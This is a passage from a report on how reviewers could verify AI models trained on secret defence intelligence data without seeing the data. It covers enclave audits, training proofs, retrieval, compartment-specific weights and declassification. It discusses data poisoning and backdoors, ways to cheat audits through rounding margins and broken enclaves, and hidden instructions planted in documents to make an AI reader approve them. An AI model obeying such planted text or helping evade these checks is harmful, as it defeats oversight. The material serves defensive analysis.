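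Tests that run a language model need far more computing power. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a system built for a company and an auditor who do not trust each other. The company sends an encrypted model into an enclave, the auditor sends encrypted test questions and the code that marks the answers, and neither sees what the other sent. The enclave publishes the score in a public log. A customer can later receive an attestation that the model answering her questions is the one that received that score.

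The researchers tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on Amazon's enclaves. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering multiple-choice questions, summaries and toxic conversations. The enclaves had limited memory and no graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run AI models, so the researchers had to compress the model. The compressed version answered 51.4 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed version on a GPU.

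The enclave was also slow, processing 1.84 tokens a second compared with the GPU's 202. Schnabl and colleagues put its cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this appears to be too low. In their price table, processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 figure matches an ordinary processor without an enclave, which cost $2.61. The researchers expect enclaves with suitable GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

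The system tests a finished model but doesn't examine its training data. It would still let a program office and an outside tester work together when neither wants to reveal its material. The tester could keep her questions secret so that the office couldn't train the model to pass them, and the office could keep the weights secret. Both would have to trust the hardware's maker. They could repeat the test on processors from two manufacturers to guard against a dishonest manufacturer or a broken processor, although Schnabl and colleagues warn that a single broken enclave would then be enough to leak the secrets. The office would worry less about a leak if both machines were in its own secure facility.

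### Did the office train on the same data?

Even if the reports pass the check, the office could show the enclave one dataset and train on another, or later add a batch to the one it had shown. To rule this out, a reviewer needs evidence that connects the approved hash to the model's final weights.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for companies that pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model on their data. Training a large model inside an enclave is impractical, so the provider trains on ordinary GPUs and keeps a record. AFTUNE divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps. The provider saves the intermediate numbers at the edges of each block and sends their hashes to the customer. After training, the customer picks blocks at random, and an enclave recomputes them and compares the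 results with the record. Each block must start with the numbers its neighbour ended on, so altering one block creates a mismatch somewhere.

In a secret project, the reviewer could take the customer's place with only the hash of the data. She would also need the hash of the base model, which the company that built it could supply directly. If the record passed her checks, she would know that the office had started with the right model and trained it on the committed reports. She could then ask the operator of the classified network to confirm that the model in service has the same final weights.

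Making the record added 11 to 28 per cent to the training time of a model with 14 billion weights, and 18 to 36 per cent for one with 8 billion, depending on the size of the blocks. Storage is a bigger problem, because the larger model's record took up 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. At the lower figure, one pass through 400,000 reports would produce about 35 terabytes. The office would have to protect all of it like the reports, since the intermediate numbers come directly from the text.

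If a cheat touches k blocks and the reviewer checks a share π of the blocks at random, her chance of catching him is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − π)ᵏ.

Jin and colleagues cite a published attack with 1,401 poisoned examples, which would affect at least 22 of the blocks where data enters the model. Checking a tenth of all such blocks would catch it 90 per cent of the time. But 250 substituted reports, about the number that can create a backdoor, would fit into four blocks of 64 examples each, and the same check would catch them only 34 per cent of the time.

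The reviewer could check all 6,250 entry blocks. At the speeds that Jin and colleagues measured for the larger model, preparing and checking each block takes about 43 seconds, so the whole job would need about three days of machine time, which several machines could share. That seems a reasonable amount of time to spend for near-certainty that nobody swapped the data. Detecting direct tampering with the weights would require checks on the other blocks as well.

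None of this would detect a false report that was already in the dataset when the office committed to it. AFTUNE would confirm that the office had trained on that report as agreed.

### Supervising older graphics processors

Many data centres, including some that armed forces use, have expensive GPUs without built-in enclaves. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* that A100 chips have no enclave support, that the newer H100 and H200 become much slower when they train in protected mode, and that only the most recent platforms, such as Nvidia's B200, fully support it. Their system combines older GPUs with an enclave on the server's main processor.

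The researchers wanted to let a regulator verify that a company had trained a model with differential privacy, the guarantee that can also protect a table of counts. In training, this means limiting how far each example can move the weights and adding random noise at every step. Noise makes the model less accurate, so the company has a motive to leave it out. In their system, the GPU does the heavy arithmetic and commits to its result. The enclave then adds the noise and updates the weights. It also has a one in ten chance of recomputing the GPU's work at each step and comparing the results. The GPU's operator cannot know in advance which steps the enclave will check.

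If the operator cheats on M steps, the chance of checking at least one of them is 1 − 0.9ᴹ, or 99.5 per cent for 50 steps. This supervision lengthened private training on language tasks by 4.4 to 14.9 per cent. Running the whole job inside the enclave would have taken 8.0 to 9.2 times as long. The language models were all versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa with fewer than 400 million weights, which is small by current standards.

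The design deliberately tolerates occasional cheating. In the researchers' experiments, a company that cheated on 50 steps or fewer gained little accuracy. Standard privacy attacks revealed no measurable extra information, though the researchers warn that a worst-case attack aimed at one person's data could increase the privacy loss by a factor of hundreds. The cheating they tested was meant to make the model more accurate, and an insider who wants a backdoor might need far fewer steps. With 16 reports to a step, 250 planted reports would occupy 16 steps, and the checks would miss all of them 19 per cent of the time. The limits on each example might weaken the backdoor, but the researchers didn't test this.

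A cheat could also exploit rounding differences. A GPU and an ordinary processor give slightly different answers to the same long calculation, so the enclave has to accept results that nearly match. The cheat could hide a small change within that margin at every step. Ge and colleagues limit the total discrepancy that the enclave will accept over a run.

Besides helping to catch cheating, the method offers a program office a way to protect its reports. Private training makes a model less likely to memorise any single report, and the department's security staff could use an attestation to confirm that this protection was in place. The model could still reveal a wiretap if many of the reports it was trained on came from that wiretap.

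### Proofs of training

Proof-of-training-data is any evidence that a particular dataset produced a particular model. The trainer keeps a transcript of the run, with the data in order, the settings, the random numbers and copies of the weights at regular intervals. A verifier retrains the model from one saved copy and checks that the result matches the next. Repeating the whole run would rule out hidden data, but if she repeats only some stretches, the trainer might have used unlisted reports in the ones she skipped.

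A verifier who retrains the model normally needs the data, and an uncleared reviewer can't have it. AFTUNE gets around this by doing the retraining in an enclave. Zero-knowledge proofs of training avoid trusted hardware altogether. Let D be the data, w₀ the weights before training and w₁ the weights afterwards. The program office publishes three hashes and proves mathematically that it knows values for which

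H(D) = h₁, H(w₀) = h₂, H(w₁) = h₃ and w₁ = Train(w₀, D).

The reviewer checks the proof and learns nothing about D except that these equations hold. She doesn't have to trust a chip's maker or the person who looks after the chip.

These proofs require an enormous amount of computation. Ge and colleagues report that proving private training can take more than 1,000 times as much work as the training, even for a model with 10 million weights. Jin and colleagues cite a system that needed up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had produced a single token, and training takes much more computation than producing a token. They also mention VeriLoRA, which applies the method to large language models, but only when engineers use LoRA, which changes a small fraction of the weights. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) counts cryptographic proof of training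 among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms he examines.

| Method | Model size in the published figures | Reported cost | Whom the reviewer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a finished model in an enclave (Schnabl and colleagues) | 8 billion weights, compressed | About 48 times the price of a GPU | The hardware supplier |
| Recording training and rechecking parts of it (Jin and colleagues) | Up to 14 billion weights | 11–36% more training time on language models | The processor's maker |
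| Supervising a GPU during private training (Ge and colleagues) | Under 0.4 billion weights for language models | 4.4–14.9% more training time | The processor's maker |
| Zero-knowledge proof of private training | 0.01 billion weights | Can exceed 1,000 times the training | Nobody, if the mathematics is sound |

The large commercial models on the department's classified networks are probably much bigger than any of these models. AFTUNE's relative overhead fell as models grew, which is encouraging, but its published tests are weak evidence of how it would perform in a run spread over thousands of GPUs.

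### Writing a test for data nobody will show you

A valid attestation establishes that a certain program ran on certain data and gave a certain answer, but not that the program was designed to answer a sensible question. Bicakci makes the same distinction for AI tools that help judge grant applications, where attestation can confirm that the approved model scored the right document but not that the score was fair.

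The engineer has to write her program without seeing any of the reports, so ordinary mistakes are hard to notice. Suppose her program finds each report's source by looking for a line that begins "Source", but in the office's files that line begins "Origin". The program would find no sources and report that none supplied more than 5 per cent, and the attestation would still be valid.

She could guard against this by testing the program on invented reports in the office's format, or by making it also release the number of reports in which it found a source. She could also supply 100 forged reports, which the program would mix into a temporary copy of the data after confirming the hash. The program would pass only if it found most of them. This would measure how well it detects forgeries she can imagine, but a foreign intelligence service that has studied the informant for years may write better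 ones.

### How short answers add up

The program office must also be careful, because the reviewer's program can leak secrets through its answers. A ten-digit score has room to encode any seven-letter surname. A dishonest reviewer, or someone who had tampered with her computer, could write a program that searches the reports for an informant's name and hides it in the digits. The security officer must therefore read the code and insist on an answer no more precise than the review needs.

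Even yes-or-no answers can reveal what is in the data if the engineer asks enough questions. Nineteen answers are enough to single out one report among 400,000, since 2¹⁹ is 524,288. If she may ask whatever she likes, she could find out whether the dataset contains a wiretap on a certain shipyard and then narrow down the month it began. The office could limit the number of questions, refuse those that depend on only a few reports, or add noise to the answers, but each of these protections also makes it harder to find a small group of planted reports.

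A "fail" result alone isn't much help to an honest engineer either. If the program finds 30 suspicious reports, someone has to read them to find out whether they are forgeries or just badly formatted. The enclave could send the list to a member of the compartment who works outside the project and tell the engineer only the number of reports. She would then depend on that person's judgment, although she could insist on a written decision about every report.

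### Who keeps the machine?

Enclaves became popular as a defence against software on somebody else's computer, but a program office could have the reviewer's test machine in its own building for months. In 2025, researchers showed that physical access to a machine can be enough to defeat current enclaves. If the office extracted the signing key, it could produce a valid attestation for a test that never took place. AFTUNE does not protect against this, because Jin and colleagues leave attacks on the enclave itself out of scope.

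The risk of such an attack depends on who the attacker is. In a treaty between hostile states, each side would have laboratories that could carry it out and a strong motive to do so. An American program manager who wanted to deceive an American reviewer would probably use an easier method, such as labeling a batch of doubtful reports as reliable before committing to the data. Breaking into a processor would also require help from specialists, who might reveal the plan. The risk is greater if a foreign service has recruited someone who maintains the machines.

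A reviewer could borrow some precautions from arms control. In the neutron protocol, the inspector picks detectors for the inspection from a larger batch and can take the rest home to test. A reviewer could ask for several identical servers. Her own staff would take one apart to look for alterations, the program's security officers would take apart another to look for hidden transmitters, and both would seal a third, which would go into the secure facility and never leave. Ansari argues that hardware for supervising AI should aim to make tampering visible, as international inspectors of civilian nuclear plants do, since no device can resist every attack.

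The simplest precaution is to put the machine in the care of someone other than the program office. The inspector general's staff or the data centre's operator could keep it in a locked room in the same secure facility and hold the key. This again requires a trusted person, which the enclave was meant to make unnecessary, but that person would only have to guard a room, without understanding machine learning or reading any reports.

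### An AI model as the reader

The most ambitious version is to put a language model inside the enclave and have it read all the data. It could look for commands hidden in reports, labels that contradict the text, and stories that seem to come from the same person under several names. It would also handle unfamiliar formats better than a program that looks for the word "Source". The engineer would see only a short summary of the findings, and the enclave would erase the model's working notes.

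If the office loaded reports from both compartments, the model could also check them for contradictions, a comparison that almost no person is allowed to make. The office would have to decide who may learn of a contradiction, because its existence alone could reveal something about the wiretap to the torpedo's designers.

The computing is affordable, but the published prototypes are too slow. At the speed Schnabl and colleagues measured, one of their enclaves would take about three and a half years to process the collection's 200 million tokens and would cost around $11,600. A single GPU without an enclave would take under 12 days. With the fivefold overhead they expect from GPU enclaves, eight GPUs would finish in about a week. These figures are rough because models usually read text faster than they write it.

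An enemy can also plant instructions for the AI reader, because intelligence reports quote intercepted emails and captured documents. Any of these might contain a sentence telling the AI to treat the text as genuine. Bicakci expects the same from grant applicants, who could hide instructions in white text, in a file's metadata or in invisible characters. His design removes such material before the model reads the document and records what it removed. This would only partly solve the problem for training data. If the office trains on the original files, the new model will learn from the hidden text, so the AI reader has to examine the originals as well as the cleaned versions. Bicakci considers hidden instructions an open problem.

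The AI reader may also share weaknesses with the model under review. If both come from the same base model and someone has corrupted it, the same phrase might make the new model misbehave and make the reader approve any report containing it. The reader should therefore come from a different company, but this gives only limited protection, because companies train their models on much of the same public text and the models may learn the same falsehoods. Such a reader would probably have accepted Curveball's false claims, as the CIA's weapons analysts did.

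Suppose two AI readers each miss half of all planted reports. If their mistakes were unrelated, a quarter of the planted reports would get past both. If they missed the same reports, half would still get past, and the second attestation would give the office no extra protection. Nobody has measured where real pairs of models fall between these two cases on intelligence reports. An AI judge missed nearly all the tainted examples in Draganov and colleagues' experiments, which is a reason not to be optimistic.

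False alarms would also require human review. If the reader wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the reports, someone in the compartment would have to check about 4,000 of them, which would take about four months at ten minutes each.

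## Can the conflict be made smaller by changing what is trained or how secret it is?

Auditors, summaries and enclaves all leave the secret training set as it is. A program office could instead keep most of its secret documents out of the weights, so that a reviewer has less to check. This already works for many tasks. The department could also lower the classification of some data so that more people may check it, but this has gone slowly and helps least with the data that is hardest to review.

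### Leaving the documents in the library

With retrieval, documents stay in a controlled store and the model reads only those that the user may see. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, describes the systems that several companies sell to American agencies. The software converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the user's question and fetches the passages whose vectors are closest to it. A common measure of closeness is

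s = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

where q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. The value is 1 when the two point in the same direction.

In German's example, an analyst who covers Iraq asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf. The software searches a library of reports she is allowed to read, and a commercial model writes an answer from what it finds. If she asks about China, the software finds nothing because her library has no reports on China.

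The software has to have the marking of every paragraph and check it before searching. In the submarine example, the patrol officer should get the sailing date without the sentence about the propeller, and one wrong marking would be enough to give him both.

Retrieval greatly reduces the access a reviewer needs. The weights contain nothing secret, so an engineer with no compartment access can test the model, and can use invented documents to test the search software and its permission checks. Withdrawing a bad source is also much easier. An office that kept Curveball's reports in a library could have deleted them when the CIA recalled them, without retraining a model. The system can also list the reports behind each answer, so an analyst who doubts an answer can read them.

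Someone with access must still check the reports in the library. A planted report does no harm until the software fetches it, but an enemy who can guess what analysts will ask can write a report to match. A model may also repeat an informant's lies as readily from a fetched report as from its training data.

### What a model cannot look up

Some tasks need more documents than a model can read at once. If a model can take in 200,000 tokens and each report has 500, it can read 400 reports, a thousandth of the 400,000 in the running example. That is plenty to find the date a submarine sailed, but far too few to work out which small changes at a shipyard usually come before a launch. An AI agent can cover more reports by searching hundreds of times and taking notes, but it may miss a pattern it doesn't search for.

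Sensor recordings are harder to keep out of training. A model can't learn from text what a quieter propeller sounds like among whales, rain and fishing boats, so it has to learn from thousands of recordings. Software could fetch the old recordings most similar to a new one, but it would need a model to compare them, and engineers would have to train that model on sonar recordings.

### Separate weights for each compartment

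Where an office has to train, it can train separate weights for each compartment and leave the base model untouched. LoRA does this cheaply. Suppose that one layer of a model multiplies its input by a square table of weights W with 4,096 rows and columns, about 16.8 million numbers. For one compartment, engineers train two thin tables, U with 16 columns and V with 16 rows, and the layer then uses

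W + UV.

The thin tables hold 131,072 numbers, 0.8 per cent as many as W. Members of the compartment get the model with this add-on, and everyone else gets the model without it. An engineer who reviews the add-on needs to be read in to only one compartment.

The arrangement becomes hard to manage when users belong to several compartments. Ten compartments allow 1,023 combinations of add-ons, and two add-ons that work well separately may interfere with each other. *Permit* (2026), a paper on access control in language models, similarly objects that the overhead of separate modules grows with the number of roles, permission levels and subjects.

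Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, measured what a more ambitious version costs. They first trained a model with 7 billion weights on public text. Each data owner then took a copy, froze it, and trained one new part, called an expert, alongside it on a separate collection. Every expert learned to work with the same frozen model, so the researchers could combine them without bringing the collections together. A router chooses which experts handle each piece of text, and the output of a layer is

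y = Σ gᵢ(x) Mᵢ(x),

where x is the input, Mᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is the weight that the router gives it. Removing an expert removes its term from the sum, and no other part of the model has seen its data. When the researchers removed the expert for news, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed at anything else.

The table shows average scores on 24 tasks for models built from public text, mathematics, educational text and code.

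| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public text only | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo, without extra tuning of the router | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Unrestricted training, same computing, half the data | 46.3 |
| Unrestricted training, twice the computing, all the data | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo kept about three-quarters of the improvement that unrestricted training on all the data produced. The loss was uneven, and on code it scored 17.3 against 27.0 for unrestricted training. The researchers used only 100 questions for each part of a test, so individual scores are rough.

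A secret program might have to skip the extra tuning. For that step, each owner picks public documents that resemble its private ones, and a selection full of articles about one shipyard's propellers would reveal what the compartment was about. Skipping the step lowered performance by 1.1 points. The scale also differs, since each expert trained on 50 billion tokens, 250 times as many as the 400,000 reports contain.

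### How much leaks from the parts

Shi and colleagues also tried to extract the training text. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematical documents and generated ten continuations per document. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90 per cent similar to the original. They extracted 1.6 per cent of the documents from a standalone model trained on the mathematics and 0.7 per cent from FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert. Even with a model that had not been trained on the documents, 0.1 per cent met this threshold.

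At a rate of 0.7 per cent, 2,800 of the 400,000 reports could be extracted from the model. The real figure might be lower, because the mathematics expert was trained on its data three times, which encourages memorisation. It might also be higher, because the test counted only near-copies, not paraphrases. The researchers recommend differential privacy for sensitive data, but it would protect a single report much better than a whole wiretap.

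A compartment's expert is therefore as secret as the compartment, and a user must belong to every compartment whose expert is switched on. The benefit to reviewers depends on the compartment's size. In the earlier example, a qualified outsider in compartment A could review A's expert without entering B, but B, with 12 members, would probably still have no suitable reviewer. Only someone in both compartments could test how the two experts behave together.

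### One model for users with different permissions

Some researchers prefer to keep everything in one set of weights and control what each user can get out of it. *SudoLM* (2024) trains a model to release restricted knowledge only to users with a secret key. *Permit* instead intervenes in the model's internal activity according to the user's permissions. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also works on internal activity, and argues against separate weights on the grounds that privileged knowledge is too entangled with a model's general abilities to isolate cleanly without making the model worse.

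The FlexOlmo results partly answer this objection. The drawbacks of separation were tolerable because the researchers kept the parts separate from the start. Separating a model into parts after it has been trained on all the data may well be as hard as the paper claims.

Controls inside one model could reduce the leaks Mehta warned about within the department, but they make a reviewer's job harder. Because all the secrets are stored in the same weights, she would need access to every compartment to test the controls properly.

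### A rehearsal that anyone can inspect

The trial on unclassified data that The Decoder reported was meant to measure performance, but it could also serve as a review. The office would build its whole pipeline, including filters, labelling instructions, training code and final tests, and run it on data that a university engineer without clearance could read.

She could plant 250 false reports and see whether the office's checks found them. She could also insert 1,000 invented names and count how many the finished model repeated, to safely estimate how much a real run might leak. Once she had approved the pipeline, someone inside the compartment would compare digital fingerprints to confirm that the office ran the same code on the secret reports. The FlexOlmo experiments were a rehearsal of this kind. They used text such as news and Reddit posts in place of closed data, so outsiders can check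 much of the work.

Approval of the code would mostly still apply to the secret run, but some settings depend on the data. A training schedule that suits a million satellite images may make a model memorise 5,000 wiretap reports, and a filter that works on invented reports may fail on real ones in a format the invented set did not include. A rehearsal also cannot show whether an analyst has mislabelled the real frigates or a real informant has lied.

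### Bringing space programs down a level

Lowering the secrecy of the data would change who may review it. The clearest recent American attempt to lower secrecy is in military space. Rosenberg, in *US Space Force working to lower programme secrecy levels*, reports that Frank Calvelli, then the Air Force official in charge of buying space systems, told the Senate that most of the Space Force's assets in orbit were special access programs (SAPs) under a policy written in 2004. Habit seems to have played a part, since the service typically labelled a new satellite or technology program either unclassified or a SAP, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon rewrites space classification policy to improve info sharing* (2024).

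Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed a new classification policy for space programs at the end of 2023, and the department announced it in January 2024. The text is classified. John Plumb, then the assistant secretary for space policy, said in Breaking Defense's *DoD ‘completely rewrites’ classification policy for secret space programs* (2024) that the policy sets minimum classifications and that a program now needs a technical reason to be a SAP. A department spokesperson said in Government Executive's *Some secret military programs are getting a little less secret* (2024) that it also takes account of how much information about space has become public. Plumb wanted to bring programs down from SAP status to top secret, for example, so that people in different parts of the department could discuss them. He was not trying to make the programs unclassified.

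That step would help a reviewer a great deal, because she would no longer need a nomination from inside the program or an open billet. If only one in 10,000 of the 1.36 million people who held top secret clearances at the start of fiscal 2016 could judge a training run, there would be 136 possible reviewers. But the holder of the data would still decide whether a reviewer needed it, so a reluctant office could refuse them all.

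Calvelli told the Senate in May 2024 that a plan to move the "vast majority" of space programs to top secret or secret would be in place that autumn. In December, General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, said that no American system had yet completed the process, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Despite New Policy, Space Force Remains Stymied by Classification* (2024). Staff had to move all of a system's information from one set of networks to another. Some systems may have finished since, but a change that takes more than a year would come too late for a training run planned for next month.

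### Hegseth's orders to share data

In a strategy memorandum on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered wider sharing of data for AI (Department of War, 2026). He gave all parts of the department 30 days to send the Chief Digital and AI Office catalogues of their data at every classification level. Intelligence data must receive "parallel treatment". The office may order the release of any departmental data "to cleared users with valid purpose, consistent with security guidelines". Officials who refuse its requests have seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering, who can resolve the matter or take it to the deputy secretary.

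This could help a second reviewer. She would learn from a catalogue that a dataset exists, whereas the auditors of secret contracts learned of a contract only when its customer asked for a service. Seven days is also much shorter than the six weeks that an objection to the inspector general may take to reach the Secretary. But the wording on security guidelines probably leaves the SAP rules in force, and the AI office would have to make the request.

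Hegseth's aim was speed, and a review takes time. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He lists some testing and certification policies as obstacles to remove, and he set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, which would include a review rule the department had made for itself. He also wants the latest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. If fine-tuned versions had to keep that pace, a review of 200 hours, or five working weeks, would take too long. Disputes over data go to the under secretary, Emil Michael, who may want the training run to go ahead.

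### An AI system for classification decisions

Officials could lower more classification markings if each decision took less work. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes an August notice in which the Air Force complained of outdated software, high error rates and frequent over-classification. The notice also mentions a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. At two minutes a page, more than 2,300 people would need a year to read the backlog once.

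On 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of Air Force AI tools. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* gives a 180-day deadline, in early April 2027, for a limited first version. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, which first make information secret. In late November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported that the rollout was going ahead.

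ACME could help a reviewer if it accurately marked each sentence of a document. An office may put a whole report in a compartment because of one sentence about a wiretap, and marking each sentence would let an engineer outside the compartment read the rest.

But ACME would be one more model that somebody has to review. If it learned from officials' past decisions, it would learn their habit of over-classifying, and a test based on the same decisions would count that habit as correct. Marking pages too low could do more harm. If ACME did this to one page in 1,000, the backlog alone would contain 140,000 such pages, and finding them would take people with access to the pages at their proper level.

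### How much is over-classified?

Senior people have long complained of over-classification. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. In 2004 a Pentagon security official told Congress that the figure might be about half. Both figures are personal impressions rather than counts. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How DOD’s Overhaul of Space Classification Will Help Operations, Industry, Allies*, Brigadier General Davin Pepper complained that space had been "over-classified for years". Many of the critics, like Pepper, want more access for their own work. Officials who guard a source may know of cases in which a small detail exposed someone, but they can't discuss them publicly.

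Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, told DefenseScoop that the vast majority of information may not be sensitive enough for a mistaken marking to matter much. He also warned that if the work is automated, software could misclassify documents faster than people do, and allies with weak computer security might fail to protect what they receive. An enemy could also piece together a secret from harmless documents, which the rule on compilations is meant to prevent. This last danger is especially serious with training data because a dataset is a compilation. Officials might safely release any one of 400,000 reports, but the full set would show which shipyards the Americans watch and which they ignore.

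Wider sharing would be both most useful and most dangerous for reports from human sources. More readers might have caught Curveball's lies sooner, but each one could also have exposed the family he had left in Iraq.

The department can also leave the data as it is and clear more people. Mondaq's *New DIU Program Creates Pathway For Nontraditional Contractors To Obtain Facility Clearances* (2026) describes CLASS ACT, a 36-month trial that can sponsor a company for a top secret facility clearance before it has a classified contract. A firm that audits AI models could use such a scheme to have cleared staff ready. However, the first round is for companies that counter unmanned craft at sea and their investors, and a facility clearance does not give anyone access to a compartment. A similar scheme for space companies still requires a government sponsor with an identified need, according to ExecutiveGov's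 *SSC’s COMSO Seeks Faster Classified Industry Access via ACES*. Access to SAPs may also be getting harder. In Dayton Daily News' *Air Force ends in-person hearings for ‘Special Access Program’ appeals*, the lawyer Dan Meyer sees "a general tightening down", though the Air Force said it ended the hearings for efficiency.

### What would stay secret and still need training

| Data | Does a model have to train on it? | Could its secrecy fall? |
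|---|---|---|
| Facts in individual reports, such as sailing dates | Seldom, since software can look them up | Often, once the fact is old or public |
| Informants' reports | Mainly to find patterns across many reports | Rarely while the source is in danger |
| Satellite images of ships | Yes | Partly, and commercial images can replace some |
| Wiretap transcripts | To learn a group's jargon or code words | Rarely while the tap is working |
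| Sonar and radar recordings of foreign weapons | Yes | Rarely, since they reveal what American sensors can detect |

Retrieval probably removes the largest share of the conflict, because many of analysts' questions are about something a report states outright. It hardly helps with sonar and radar recordings. Separate weights and rehearsals would make those recordings easier to review, but someone would still have to listen to them and check the labels.

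Suppose an office can leave 240,000 of its 400,000 reports in a library, and the department can lower half of the rest to ordinary top secret. These shares are invented. That would leave 80,000 compartmented reports to train on. If all 250 planted reports were among them, a random sample of 500 would have a 79 per cent chance of including at least one, compared with 27 per cent for the full collection. One person could read all 80,000 in about 16 months, instead of nearly seven years for the full collection. But if the 80,000 all belonged to a compartment with 12 members, the expected number of qualified outsiders in it would still be 0.12.
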